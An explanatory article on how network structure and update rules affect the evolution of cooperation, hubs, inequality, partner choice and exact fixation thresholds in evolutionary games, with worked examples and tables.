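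Birth–death updating can also raise cooperation in such games. Ohtsuki and Nowak also study a snowdrift game in which each driver gains b from a clear road and the work costs c, which two shovellers split equally. Death–birth and imitation updating always raise cooperation in this game. Birth–death updating raises it if b/c is above 3/2 and lowers it if b/c is below 3/2, whatever the number of neighbours.

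*Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* (Cassese, 2018) analyses the closely related hawk–dove game, in which two hawks fight over a prize and the loser is injured, while two doves share it. If an injury lowers the loser's payoff by three times the value of the prize, two thirds of a well-mixed population are doves. On a network where each individual has four neighbours, the corrected payoffs give 83% doves under birth–death updating and 100% under death–birth updating. Network structure can therefore eliminate hawks, whereas the mean-field equation always predicts some hawks if the prize has any value.

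In coordination games, the update rule affects which convention takes over from the wider range of starting shares. In the earlier stag hunt, where two stag hunters earn 6 each and two hare hunters earn 3 each, stag hunting needs a starting share above 67% to take over a well-mixed population. When each player has four neighbours, the threshold is 30% under death–birth updating and 83% under birth–death updating. Birth–death updating always increases the advantage of the risk-dominant strategy, which here is hare hunting. Death–birth updating can instead favour the convention with the higher payoff for everyone, because players in a cluster mostly earn what their strategy earns against itself.

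Network structure can even stop strategies from cycling. Ohtsuki and Nowak examined a rock–paper–scissors game whose oscillations grow in a well-mixed population until two of the three strategies are lost. On a network where each individual has three neighbours, the oscillations died down to a stable mixture of all three strategies under death–birth and imitation updating, but kept growing under birth–death updating.

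### Is this kin selection?

In 1964 William Hamilton had proposed a similar rule, that selection favours helping a relative if rb > c, where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's gene. On a network, offspring live beside their parents, so neighbours tend to be kin. Ohtsuki and colleagues remarked on the "beautiful similarity" between b/c > k and Hamilton's b/c > 1/r, and described the degree k as an inverse measure of relatedness.

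But relatedness alone does not predict whether helping spreads. Peter Taylor showed in 1992 that local competition can exactly cancel the effect of relatedness. In his model, a large population consists of groups of equal size, all adults die after breeding, and some offspring move to other groups before competing for places. Suppose each group has ten adults and 10% of offspring leave. With asexual reproduction, two members of a group then have a relatedness of about 0.30. If only relatedness mattered, selection would favour helping a group member when b/c exceeded about 3.3.

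The help, however, adds b − c offspring to the group, and these take places from others. Of the extra offspring, 90% stay at home, and 90% of the rivals they meet there were also born in the group. Those rivals, who include the helper's own offspring, have an average relatedness of 0.37 to the helper. Each extra offspring therefore costs the helper 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.37, or 0.30, in lost relatives. The total effect is

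−c + 0.30b − 0.30(b − c) = −0.70c

The benefit b cancels out at any group size and any rate of dispersal, because limited movement raises relatedness and competition among relatives by the same amount. This cancellation depends on details of the life cycle, such as whether generations overlap and whether help improves fertility or survival. Under birth–death updating on a network, the cancellation is nearly complete, and b contributes only to the small disadvantage that cooperators have in any finite population.

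Grafen's *An inclusive fitness analysis of altruism on a cyclical network* (2007) applied the same inclusive fitness accounting to death–birth updating on a ring. Inclusive fitness adds up an action's effects on the actor and on everyone else, weighted by relatedness. Grafen found that immediate neighbours on a ring of N individuals have a relatedness of (N−5)/(N+1). With N = 100, this is 0.94, much higher than the 1/2 we would get by interpreting relatedness r as 1/k, where k is the number of neighbours.

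The critical ratio is nevertheless about 2, because the places that a helped neighbour wins would otherwise go to other close relatives. A cooperator's own rivals are the individuals two steps away, whose relatedness to it is 0.88, so losing a place to one of them is a net loss of 1 − 0.88, or about 0.12. The helped neighbour's rivals are the cooperator's other neighbour and the individual three steps away, whose average relatedness to the cooperator is also 0.88. The helped neighbour's own relatedness is 0.94, so each place it wins is a net gain of only 0.94 − 0.88, or about 0.06. When calculated from unrounded values, the ratio of loss to gain equals the threshold for N = 100 and k = 2, which is about 2.04.

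Grafen concluded that the network rule fits within a framework biologists had used for decades, and complained that they underrated the framework's power and scope. Taylor, Day and Wild likewise treated fixation probability and inclusive fitness as methods that give equivalent results under suitable assumptions. On this view, a network is another way to make neighbours related, and the failure of birth–death updating to favour cooperation is another example of competition among kin. Kin selection also explains why high clustering is not enough for cooperation, since the relatives who lose places count as well as those who receive help.

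Nowak and his collaborators prefer to treat population structure as a separate mechanism. In their 2010 review, they call it spatial selection, in which cooperators prevail by clustering in physical or other spaces. One reason for a separate name is that the model also covers habits, which people can copy from neighbours who are not their kin. Another is that Hamilton's rule does not give the threshold directly. As Grafen himself stresses, its costs and benefits are not the c and b of the game, and one has to derive them from the network and the update rule.

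The two sides agree on all the thresholds. The kin-selection account of the b/c > k rule is correct if relatedness means only that two individuals are more likely than average to have the same strategy, which applies to copied habits as well as to genes, but it is too narrow if relatedness means family ties. The methods have also converged, since Allen and Nowak proved the rule using identity by descent, a standard measure of relatedness. Identity by descent is the chance that two individuals inherited their strategy from a common ancestor without mutation.

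## Uneven and changing networks

In most real networks a few individuals, the hubs, have far more neighbours than everyone else. If payoffs add up over all links, a hub can earn more than its neighbours whichever strategy it uses, so they tend to copy it. In simulations, hubs have often raised cooperation well above its level on regular networks. But the effect depends on how the model calculates payoffs, and the hubs receive much of the benefit.

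### Simulations on scale-free networks

The usual model of a very uneven network is the scale-free network, in which the share of individuals with k neighbours falls as a power of k. Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert's method builds such a network by adding individuals one at a time. Each newcomer links to m existing members and is more likely to choose those who already have many neighbours. In the resulting network, the share with k neighbours falls roughly as 1/k³. With m = 2, individuals average four neighbours, as on a square grid, but half have only two, while the best-connected individual in a network of 10,000 has about 200.

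Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco reported in 2005 that such networks promote cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the snowdrift game. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, added the stag hunt and compared several kinds of network. They used the payoffs 1, S, T and 0, with 10,000 players, half of whom started as cooperators. Except in the well-mixed case, players had four neighbours on average. In each generation, everyone played once with every neighbour and added up the payoffs. Players then updated by the replicator rule from the lattice simulations, adjusted for unequal numbers of neighbours. If player x picked a neighbour y that had earned more, it copied y with probability

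(P_y − P_x) / (k_max D)

where P is total payoff, k_max is the larger of the two players' numbers of neighbours, and D is the largest payoff difference possible in one game. After 10,000 generations, Santos and colleagues averaged the share of cooperators over the next 1,000.

| Population | Snowdrift game | Stag hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | Coexistence | Cooperators lose if x* is above one half | Full defection |
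| Slightly uneven random network | Defectors outnumber cooperators only at higher T | Cooperators survive in some games with x* above one half | Cooperators survive in some games |
| Scale-free, links shuffled | Cooperators dominate at every T | Cooperators survive in more of these games | Cooperators survive in more games |
| Scale-free, as grown | Defectors die out at every T | Cooperators eliminate defectors in games where the two coexisted on the shuffled network | Cooperators survive at more negative S |

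Shuffling swaps the ends of randomly chosen links, so everyone keeps the same number of neighbours but has different ones. In a network grown by Barabási and Albert's method, the oldest members have the most neighbours and tend to be neighbours of one another. Shuffling removes this tendency. The last two rows therefore show that cooperation depends on which neighbours the hubs have, as well as how many.

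Santos and colleagues explained the results by two opposing effects. Random networks contain many long-range links, which break up compact clusters and so hurt cooperators when S is negative. Unevenness helps cooperators more than the long-range links hurt them. The pattern held in populations from 100 to 100,000, though random variation made it less clear in the smallest ones. It also held under any copying rule in which players copy only higher earners and are more likely to copy those with a larger lead.

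### Why hubs keep cooperating

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, a cooperating hub with 40 neighbours, half of whom cooperate, earns 20 − 10 = 10. A defector with four neighbours earns at most 6, when all four cooperate. The defector may therefore copy the hub, but the hub will not copy the defector. If everyone instead had four neighbours, half of them cooperators, a cooperator would earn 1 and a defector 3.

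A defecting hub in the same position earns 30, even more than a cooperating one. But each hub's neighbours start to copy it, so the cooperating hub's income rises towards 40 and the defecting hub's falls towards zero. The defecting hub's neighbours may then earn more than it does, and it may copy one that cooperates. Masuda (2007), in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, found that hubs settled on cooperation early and rarely changed strategy afterwards, while players with few neighbours switched more often.

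The same arithmetic shows why links between hubs matter. Suppose that only one of the defecting hub's 40 neighbours still cooperates, so the hub earns 1.5. If that neighbour is an ordinary player with three other neighbours, all cooperators, it earns 2.5. The hub picks it with probability 1/40 and then copies it with probability 1/80, so the hub's chance of switching is about 0.03% per generation. If the neighbour is a hub with 39 other neighbours, all cooperators, it earns 38.5, and the chance of switching rises to about 1.2%. In this example, a cooperating hub is therefore about 37 times as likely as an ordinary cooperator to convert the defecting hub in a given generation.

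*From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks* (Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos, 2012) found that when individuals play a Prisoner's Dilemma on a regular network, the population as a whole behaves as if it were playing a coexistence game. On an uneven network, it behaves as if it were playing a coordination game. This fits the account of hubs, since cooperators have to occupy enough hubs before their advantage can grow.

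### Averaging payoffs and paying for links

A hub's advantage comes from playing more games, and it may earn less per game than its neighbours. In the example, the cooperating hub averages 0.25 per game, while a defector with four neighbours, two of them cooperators, averages 0.75. If players compared average payoffs instead of totals, the hub would copy the defector.

Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, compared adding up payoffs with averaging them for the full range of two-player games. They found that averaging can completely remove the advantage of uneven networks. The choice makes little difference on regular networks, where adding up payoffs from k neighbours only makes selection k times as strong as averaging does. Earlier researchers could therefore use the two methods interchangeably on regular networks.

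According to *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors* (McAvoy, Rao and Hauert, 2021), there is no canonical way to define an individual's overall payoff on an uneven network. Adding up the payoffs from each encounter makes sense if they accumulate, as food does. Averaging them makes more sense if people judge a behaviour by how well it works in a typical encounter.

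The number of games an individual plays may also rise with its number of neighbours, but less than proportionally. If everyone on a random network starts games equally often, each time with a random neighbour, the number of games played by an individual with k neighbours is proportional to 1 + k/k̄, where k̄ is the average number of neighbours. If k̄ is 4, a hub with 40 neighbours plays about seven times as many games as someone with two, although it has 20 times as many neighbours. Maciejewski and colleagues found that uneven networks supported more cooperation than regular ones when interactions were infrequent, but that the two were almost indistinguishable when interactions were frequent.

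Maintaining links can also lower a player's payoff. Masuda subtracted a participation cost h from every payoff and compared two networks of 5,000 players with an average of eight neighbours each. One was scale-free, and the other was regular, with every player having exactly eight neighbours chosen at random. The cost had no effect on the regular network because it reduced everyone's total payoff equally. On the scale-free network, hubs lost the most. The table shows the results for a Prisoner's Dilemma on the border with the snowdrift game (S = 0 before the cost).

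| Cost per link, h | Where the scale-free network had more cooperation |
|---|---|
| Below 0.24 | Over a wide range of T, as in the earlier simulations |
| 0.3 | T from 1 to 1.4 |
| 0.6 | T from 1 to 1.1 |
| 1 | Nowhere |

Two cooperators each earn 1 before the cost, so a cost of 30% of that already removes much of the advantage. Above h = 0.24, players with more neighbours earned less, and strategies began to spread from poorly connected players to hubs rather than the reverse. When h was 2 or more, about half the scale-free population still cooperated after 5,000 generations, whatever the value of T. Masuda did not count this as an advantage, because it happened only because poorly connected players were very slow to give up their initial strategies. Some kept them for more than 300,000 generations.

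Setting the payoff for mutual defection to zero therefore matters here, although it makes no difference in the replicator equation. On an uneven network where payoffs add up, adding a constant to every payoff changes the hubs' totals most, so S and T no longer describe the game completely. The large gains found by Santos and colleagues apply to games in which two defectors neither gain nor lose by meeting. Masuda suggests that environmental problems and political conflicts may be different, because people often cannot avoid taking part and the best available outcome may still be a loss.

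### Hubs under weak selection

These simulations used strong selection. When selection is weak, an individual's position affects its chance of taking over even if payoffs have no effect. In a line of three individuals under death–birth updating, the middle one's offspring fill every vacancy at either end, while the two ends compete to fill the middle. A neutral mutant therefore takes over half the time if it starts in the middle and a quarter of the time if it starts at an end. Under birth–death updating, the chances are one fifth in the middle and two fifths at each end, because the offspring of both ends always replace the middle individual.

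The average fixation probability over the three positions is 1/3 under both rules, the usual neutral value of 1/N. But Maciejewski and colleagues note that mutants may not arise equally often in every position. If mutations occur at birth, two thirds of mutants start in the middle under birth–death updating, and a neutral mutant's average chance of fixation falls to about 27%. Comparing a strategy's fixation probability with 1/N can then lead to the wrong conclusion about whether selection favours it.

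Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph*, analysed the donation game under death–birth updating and weak selection. They found that a neutral mutant's chance of taking over is proportional to its number of neighbours. Their approximation gives two different thresholds for cooperation:

- If a cooperator pays c for each neighbour and gives each one b, then b/c must exceed the average number of neighbours.
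- If a cooperator pays c in total and divides b among all its neighbours, then b/c must exceed the harmonic mean of the numbers of neighbours, which is the reciprocal of their average reciprocal.

The harmonic mean is below the ordinary average on every uneven network. On a large scale-free network with an average of four neighbours, the two thresholds are 4 and about 2.7, whereas both are 4 on a regular network. By this estimate, unevenness helps only when a cooperator's cost and total benefit are fixed. In both cases, unevenness also weakens the effect of selection, so passing the threshold increases the chance of a takeover less than it would on a regular network.

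Even the first threshold may be too low. Li and colleagues mention an earlier approximation by Tomohiko Konno that uses the average number of neighbours that an individual's neighbours have. On an uneven network, this is usually higher than the average number of neighbours per individual, because hubs are neighbours of many individuals. The exact threshold depends on the network's full structure.

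In 2021, McAvoy, Rao and Hauert found that helping could evolve under birth–death updating at intermediate selection intensities, where there is enough noise for a rare mutant to become established and enough selection for it to spread. Theorists generally believe that this rule cannot favour cooperation on any network under weak selection, though nobody had proved this when the paper was written.

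### Who receives the benefits

More cooperation does not mean that everyone gains equally. *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* (McAvoy, Allen and Nowak, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of help. A producer may incur a cost for each neighbour and give each one the full benefit, as in the usual donation game. It may incur a fixed cost and divide a fixed benefit among its neighbours, as when a donor's blood goes to several patients. Or it may incur a fixed cost for something all its neighbours can enjoy in full, such as a clean park or open-source software. On a regular network these are the same game with rescaled costs and benefits, but on an uneven network their outcomes can differ greatly.

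Their main example is a "rich club", a core of m individuals connected to everyone, surrounded by n others connected only to the core. Under pairwise comparison, weak selection never favours producers on a regular network, but in a large rich club with a core of six, it favours producers of the first kind of help if b/c exceeds about 23. For the other two kinds, the critical ratio approaches zero as n grows, so selection can favour producers who divide a fixed benefit even when the cost of helping exceeds the benefit.

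The account of hubs suggests why. The more people at the edge produce, the richer the core becomes, and the more others copy its members. Producing therefore spreads most strongly from a core whose followers also produce, and the cost of producing is small compared with what the core receives.

The poorer members can end up worse off than if nobody helped. Suppose that six core members are each linked to everyone else in a group of 100, while the other 94 are linked only to the core. Everyone gives up 1 unit of payoff to produce a benefit of 2 units, divided equally among their neighbours. Each person at the edge gives a third of a unit to each core member. Core members divide their own benefit among 99 neighbours, so someone at the edge gives up 1 unit and receives only 0.12 in total.

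| | Receives | Pays | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 6 core members | 31.4 | 1 | 30.4 |
| Each of 94 others | 0.12 | 1 | −0.88 |

The population gains 100 units overall, but the core gains about 183 and the others lose about 83. With the first kind of help, even the poorest gain when everyone produces, because selection favours it only if b exceeds c. Payoffs are still proportional to the number of neighbours, so in this rich club a core member would earn 16.5 times as much as someone at the edge.

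Sharing each pool equally does not remove the inequality either. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) considers a population in which everyone cooperates and each individual's pool is shared equally with its neighbours. Hubs belong to more pools, so they receive more. On a scale-free network with an average of four neighbours, the Gini coefficient is about 0.31, where 0 means perfect equality and a value close to 1 means one person has nearly everything. The incomes of two people chosen at random differ, on average, by about 62% of the mean income.

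A 2026 *Nature* paper by Sheng, Su, Plotkin and colleagues, with an author correction published that August, analyses how rules for dividing collective gains can promote cooperation while increasing inequality. According to Penn Today, cooperation tends to benefit the better connected, and the way a society divides gains can encourage cooperation by concentrating wealth. Plotkin concludes that policymakers must weigh the value of cooperation against the inequality that comes with it.

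*Personalised strategy of allocating social goods in structured populations* (2025) studies donors who can choose who benefits. It finds that choosing the best recipients lowers the threshold for cooperation much further on scale-free networks than on more even ones. Giving to a single neighbour tends to work best. On very uneven networks, it can help if donors with relatively few neighbours give to someone with more, which directs benefits towards those who already receive the most.

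### When individuals change partners

In all of these models, a cooperator is stuck with its neighbours. If it can leave defectors, they lose income, and the game changes. Take the donation game in a large population where links form and break much faster than strategies change. Suppose that a link between a cooperator and a defector exists only a fraction r as much of the time as one between two cooperators, and that payoffs add up. Multiplying each payoff by the relative time for which the link exists gives the effective game:

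| Payoff to the row player | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c | −rc |
| Defect | rb | 0 |

If r is below 1 − c/b, cooperating is the best reply to cooperation. The Prisoner's Dilemma has become a stag hunt, in which cooperators take over if their share is above

x* = rc / [(b−c)(1−r)]

With b = 2 and c = 1, cooperation cannot take over if r is above one half. If r is one quarter, cooperation takes over whenever its initial share is above one third. This result also depends on players comparing total payoffs rather than averages. A defector loses partners but still gets b from each cooperator it meets, so a rare defector among cooperators would do better than they do if players compared averages.

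Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (*Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, 2006) simulated partner choice on a network with a fixed number of links. Players were satisfied with links to cooperators and dissatisfied with links to defectors. When a cooperator wanted to leave a defector, the Fermi rule determined whether it succeeded, so the player with the higher payoff was more likely to get its way. If the cooperator won, it replaced the link with one to a random neighbour of the defector. A defector's neighbours are a reasonable place to look for a cooperator, since defectors also seek links to cooperators. When two defectors wanted to leave each other, the same rule determined which kept its end of the link.

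Selection was fairly weak, with β = 0.005, so even cooperators with low payoffs could often leave defectors. For example, if b = 2, c = 1 and each player has 30 neighbours, half of them cooperators, a cooperator earns nothing and a defector earns 30. The cooperator's attempt to leave the defector still succeeds 46% of the time.

The outcome depended on W, the speed of rewiring divided by the speed of strategy updating. In a population of 1,000 with an average of 30 neighbours, the results at W = 0 matched those for a well-mixed population. As W rose, cooperation spread in games less favourable to it. Above a critical value of about 4, cooperators eliminated defectors even with b/c = 2, although the rule for fixed regular networks would require b/c to exceed 30. The critical W was higher when players had more neighbours, because there were more links to rewire.

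Everyone started with the same number of neighbours, but rewiring made the network uneven. It was most uneven near the critical W, where the few surviving cooperators attracted many links and became hubs. At higher W, more cooperators survived and competed for links, so the network was more even. Partner choice can therefore create the hubs that help cooperation, although cooperation lasts in this model only if individuals rewire fast enough. The model's assumptions also favour cooperators, because everyone can tell who defects and can change partners without losing any payoff.

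Changes to a network can also undermine cooperation. Erol Akçay modelled networks that change as their members become more cooperative. According to Penn Today, Akçay found that cooperation is more likely when connected individuals are closely related, but that cooperation can then change the network in ways that cause its own collapse.

Exact theory is harder to develop for networks that change over time than for fixed ones, and a 2026 review by Wang and colleagues places it in the most difficult of three categories of mathematical work. A new payoff rule on a fixed network doesn't change neutral drift, so theorists can reuse earlier calculations. If the links change, strategies spread differently even when payoffs have no effect, so the calculation has to start again from neutral drift. Theorists have done this for some changing networks under weak selection, but the full takeover by cooperators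 at a critical rewiring speed comes from simulations.

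## Exact conditions for any fixed network

The approximations for uneven networks disagree because each replaces the network with some average number of neighbours. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) gives an exact formula for the critical ratio on any fixed network under weak selection. The ratio depends only on how long ago two individuals' ancestries met.

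### Tracing strategies back to a common ancestor

If payoffs have no effect, then under death–birth updating each individual is the offspring of a random neighbour of the place it occupies. We can therefore trace an individual's ancestry by stepping from its place to a random neighbouring place, then to a random neighbour of that place, and so on. The ancestries of two individuals are two such random walks, which merge when they meet.

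The coalescence time τ_ij is the average number of steps until walks from i and j meet, if one of the two, chosen at random, moves at each step. It is zero if i and j are the same place. Otherwise,

τ_ij = 1 + ½ Σ_k (p_ik τ_kj + p_jk τ_ik)

where p_ik is the probability that a walk at i moves to k. In words, the walks take one step and then need the average time from wherever that step leaves them. There is one such equation for every pair of places, and solving them all together gives every meeting time.

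Allen and colleagues proved that τ_ij is also the average number of steps during which i and j have different strategies, if drift starts with one cooperator in a random place and runs until one strategy has taken over.

Now take a walk of n steps, starting at a place chosen in proportion to its number of neighbours, and let t_n be the average meeting time between its two ends. The starting places have these weights because a neutral mutant's chance of taking over is proportional to its number of neighbours. Three of these times matter:

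- t₁ is how long an individual and its neighbour differ. The shorter it is, the more help a cooperator gets from other cooperators.
- t₂ is how long an individual differs from a competitor, who lives two steps away. While they differ, only one of them pays the cost.
- t₃ is how long an individual differs from its competitor's neighbours. The longer it is, the less help reaches a cooperator's competitors.

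A cooperator's lead in help received is proportional to b(t₃ − t₁), and its extra cost to ct₂. Under weak selection, a lone cooperator in a random place takes over with probability

ρ ≈ 1/N + (w/2N)[b(t₃ − t₁) − ct₂]

so if t₃ is longer than t₁, the critical ratio is

(b/c)* = t₂ / (t₃ − t₁)

Here, an individual's payoff is averaged over its neighbours. Allen and colleagues also derive versions of the formula for total payoffs and for birth–death updating. In simulations of four kinds of network with 100 individuals, the formula remained accurate when cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5%.

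For regular networks, *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) gives the three times as N − 1, N − 2 and N + N/k − 3. With 100 individuals and four neighbours each, the times are 99, 98 and 122 steps, so the threshold is 98/(122 − 99) ≈ 4.26, as found earlier.

### A line of four individuals

Four individuals in a line, numbered 1 to 4, are few enough to solve by hand. Take walks from 1 and 2. If the first one moves, it can only go to 2, and they meet. If the second one moves, it goes to 1, where they meet, or to 3. Only one step in four therefore leaves them apart, at 1 and 3. The same reasoning for the other pairs gives

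τ₁₂ = 1 + τ₁₃/4

τ₁₃ = 1 + τ₂₃/2 + τ₁₂/4 + τ₁₄/4

τ₁₄ = 1 + τ₁₃

τ₂₃ = 1 + τ₁₃/2

By symmetry, τ₃₄ equals τ₁₂ and τ₂₄ equals τ₁₃. Substituting the other three equations into the second gives τ₁₃ = 32/7, and then τ₁₂ = 15/7, τ₁₄ = 39/7 and τ₂₃ = 23/7.

A one-step walk is equally likely to cross any of the three links, so t₁ is the average of 15/7, 23/7 and 15/7, or 53/21. A two-step walk returns to its start two thirds of the time and otherwise ends two places away, so t₂ is a third of 32/7, or 32/21. A three-step walk ends across an outer link with probability 1/2, across the middle link with probability 5/12, and at the far end of the line with probability 1/12. This makes t₃ equal to 61/21. The critical ratio is

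(b/c)* = 32/(61 − 53) = 4

and a lone cooperator takes over with probability 1/4 + (w/21)(b − 4c).

The individuals in this line have only 1.5 neighbours on average, yet b/c must exceed 4 for selection to favour cooperation. If we link the two ends to make a ring, t₃ equals t₁ and no benefit is large enough. The line is the only one of the six connected networks of four individuals on which selection can favour cooperation.

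### Stars and how to repair them

A star has one hub, and every other individual is a leaf linked only to the hub. Each step of a walk goes from hub to leaf or from leaf to hub, so the two ends of a one-step or three-step walk are always the hub and a random leaf. Therefore t₃ equals t₁, and selection never favours cooperation. The leaves compete only with one another for the hub's place, and they all receive the same help from the hub, whether or not they cooperate.

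Allen and colleagues found that a few extra links can change this. The table gives critical ratios for networks with very many leaves.

| Network | Average number of neighbours | Critical b/c |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 2 | None |
| Two stars, linked hub to hub | 2 | 2.5 |
| Two stars, linked leaf to leaf | 2 | 2.8 |
| Two stars, linked hub to leaf | 2 | 3 |
| Many stars, with every hub linked to every other | 2 | 1.5 |
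| Wheel (leaves linked in a ring) | 4 | 7.7 |
| Ceiling fan (leaves linked in pairs) | 3 | 8 |

When the hubs of two stars are linked, the stars can compete. Leaves tend to copy their hub, so a cooperating hub gets help from its leaves, while a defecting hub ends up among defectors. The cooperating hub is therefore a strong candidate to replace the defecting hub when it dies. The critical ratio is 4 in the smallest case, the line of four, which has one leaf per hub, and it falls to about 2.7 with ten leaves per hub. On a ceiling fan, cooperation is possible only with at least six leaves, and the critical ratio with six is 58.

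### Strong ties

On large networks where, roughly, no individual has a substantial share of all the links, the formula simplifies to (b/c)* = 1/p̄. Here p̄ is a weighted average, over individuals, of the probability that a two-step random walk returns to its start. This is the probability that a random neighbour of yours, choosing one of its own neighbours at random, picks you. If everyone has k equally weighted neighbours, p̄ = 1/k, which gives the b/c > k rule.

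The return probability rises if links differ in strength. If everyone has one partner with a link of strength W and ten other neighbours with links of strength 1, the critical ratio in a large population is (W+10)²/(W²+10). Here, strength determines both how much an interaction counts and how often one neighbour replaces the other. The ratio falls from 11 when W is 1 to 3.6 when W is 10 and 1.2 when W is 100. Even if all N individuals in a population are linked to one another, cooperation becomes possible if each has one partner with a link stronger than √N + 2, which is 12 when N is 100.

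Whether a network supports cooperation can therefore depend on what a researcher counts as a link. Allen and colleagues examined association networks of Grevy's zebras and Asiatic wild asses. Both networks were dense and behaved like well-mixed populations when the researchers included every observed association, but both could support cooperation when they gave most weight to preferred companions.

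### When selection favours spite

If t₃ is shorter than t₁, a cooperator's competitors receive more help than the cooperator does, and the critical ratio is negative. Cooperation then cannot succeed, however large the benefit, but selection can favour spite.

In a well-mixed population, the critical ratio is −(N−1). A spiteful individual that gives up c of its own payoff to inflict a total harm h lowers everyone else's payoff by h/(N−1), so it gains on them only if h exceeds (N−1)c. This threshold is 2c in a population of three and 99c in a population of 100.

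Allen and colleagues calculated the critical ratio for every connected network of up to seven individuals.

| Individuals | Connected networks | Can favour cooperation | Can favour spite | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| 6 | 112 | 43 | 65 | 4 |
| 7 | 853 | 400 | 450 | 3 |

They also generated 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 individuals by ten methods, and 71% could favour cooperation. That percentage depends on how many dense networks the sample contains, since cooperation becomes harder and eventually impossible as the average number of neighbours grows. In every random network that could favour cooperation, the critical ratio was higher than the average number of neighbours. Konno's estimate of the critical ratio, the average number of neighbours that an individual's neighbours have, was reasonable for many networks but very inaccurate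 for others. Even a full list of how many neighbours each individual has does not determine the critical ratio, because some networks with identical lists have different ratios.

### One number for every two-strategy game

The same meeting times determine the result for other games. Let an A-player earn a from A and b from B, while a B-player earns c from A and d from B (so b and c are again not a benefit and a cost). Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009), in *Strategy selection in structured populations*, proved that under weak selection, A is more common than B in the long run if

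σa + b > c + σd

The structure coefficient σ depends on the population structure, the update rule and the mutation rate, but not on the payoffs. Under weak selection, payoffs have small effects that add up, so the condition for selection to favor A must have the form k₁a + k₂b > k₃c + k₄d. The names A and B are arbitrary, so swapping them must give the condition for B. This forces k₁ to equal k₄ and k₂ to equal k₃, and σ is k₁/k₂. The proof covers update rules in which payoffs affect births and everyone is equally likely to die, or payoffs affect deaths and everyone is equally likely to reproduce.

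If σ is above 1, what a strategy earns against itself counts for more than what it earns against the other strategy. Putting the donation game's payoffs into the condition gives

(b/c)* = (σ+1)/(σ−1)

where b and c are the benefit and cost once more. Anyone who knows the critical ratio can therefore calculate σ, and vice versa.

| Population under death–birth updating, rare mutation | σ | Example | Critical b/c in the example |
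|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 1 − 2/N | 0.98 for N = 100 | −99 |
| Ring | 3 − 8/N | 2.92 for N = 100 | 2.04 |
| Large regular network | (k+1)/(k−1) | 1.67 for k = 4 | 4 |
| Star | 1 | 1 for any N of at least 3 | None |

On a star, σ is 1 at every mutation rate. In simulations by Tarnita and colleagues, σ fell on the ring as mutation became more frequent.

The coefficient is most useful for games other than the donation game. In the earlier stag hunt, two stag hunters earn 6 each, two hare hunters earn 3 each, and in a mixed pair the stag hunter earns 1 and the hare hunter 5. Stag hunting is more common if 6σ + 1 > 5 + 3σ, which requires σ > 4/3. On a large regular network, this condition holds when each individual has fewer than seven neighbours. On a star, as in a large well-mixed population, hare hunting is more common.

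A low critical ratio doesn't necessarily mean that a network gives cooperators a large advantage, and *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) cautions against comparing two structures by this ratio alone. For example, a network of two stars with linked hubs and 49 leaves each has a critical ratio of 2.5, while a regular network of 100 individuals with four neighbours each has a ratio of 4.3. Yet with b = 10, c = 1 and w = 0.001, a lone cooperator takes over 1.007% of the time on the stars and 1.066% of the time on the regular network. Leaves quickly copy their hub, so individuals on the stars seldom differ for long, and payoffs have little time to affect the outcome. The regular network gives cooperators the better chance once b/c is above about 4.4.

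### Public goods games

Coalescence times can also give thresholds for games played in groups. In *Spatial public goods games on any population structure* (Wang and Su, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026), each individual organises a group made up of itself and its neighbours. In each group, every contributor gives c, and all members equally share the total multiplied by r. An individual with k neighbours therefore plays in k + 1 groups.

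Stars never support cooperation in the donation game, but they do here if r is above 4. Each leaf belongs to two groups, its own pair with the hub and the hub's large group. A contributing leaf pays 2c and gets back rc/2 from its own pair. Since all leaves get the same share from the large group, a contributing leaf earns more than a non-contributing one only if rc/2 exceeds 2c, which requires r to be above 4.

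This support is weaker than it appears. At r = 4, a leaf gets back what it contributes, so the star favours contributing only when it is no longer a sacrifice for the leaf. Linking the hubs of two large stars lowers the threshold to about 1.8 under death–birth updating, and at that value a contributor gets back less than it puts in, even in a group of two. If payoffs are summed over groups instead of averaged, linked stars favour contributing whenever it benefits the group, which is when r is above 1.

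Wang and Su examined all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight individuals. Under death–birth updating, 99% had a threshold of 30 or less in the public goods game, compared with 32% in the donation game, and 52% could not support donation at any benefit. Only the fully connected networks never supported contributing in the public goods game. Under pairwise comparison and birth–death updating, no network supported donation, while nearly all supported contributing. However, groups in these networks have at most eight members, so contributors always get back more than they put in when r is above 8, and the limit of 30 therefore includes many cases without a real dilemma.

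The same caution applies to their four real networks, here under death–birth updating with average payoffs.

| Network | Average group size | Critical r, public goods game | Critical b/c, donation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 barn swallows in bodily contact | 7.2 | 11.0 | 56 |
| 16 allied tribes in New Guinea | 8.3 | 13.3 | 169 |
| 29 Australian classmates | 11.5 | 16.6 | 129 |
| 69 groups of species in the Everglades | 26.5 | 51.8 | 445 |

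Wang and Su conclude that group games could explain why cooperation is so widespread in the real world. But every critical r in the table is larger than the average group size, so at those values a contributor in a group of average size would get back more than it put in. Selection favors cooperation only at these higher values of r because the other members receive the same return whether or not they contribute.

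Groups have one clear advantage for cooperators, which is that members of a group organised by a common neighbour affect one another's payoffs even if they have no direct link. Clustering therefore matters in this game. In Wang and Su's small-world networks, where random rewiring gradually breaks up triangles of mutual neighbours, more triangles lowered the critical r under death–birth updating.

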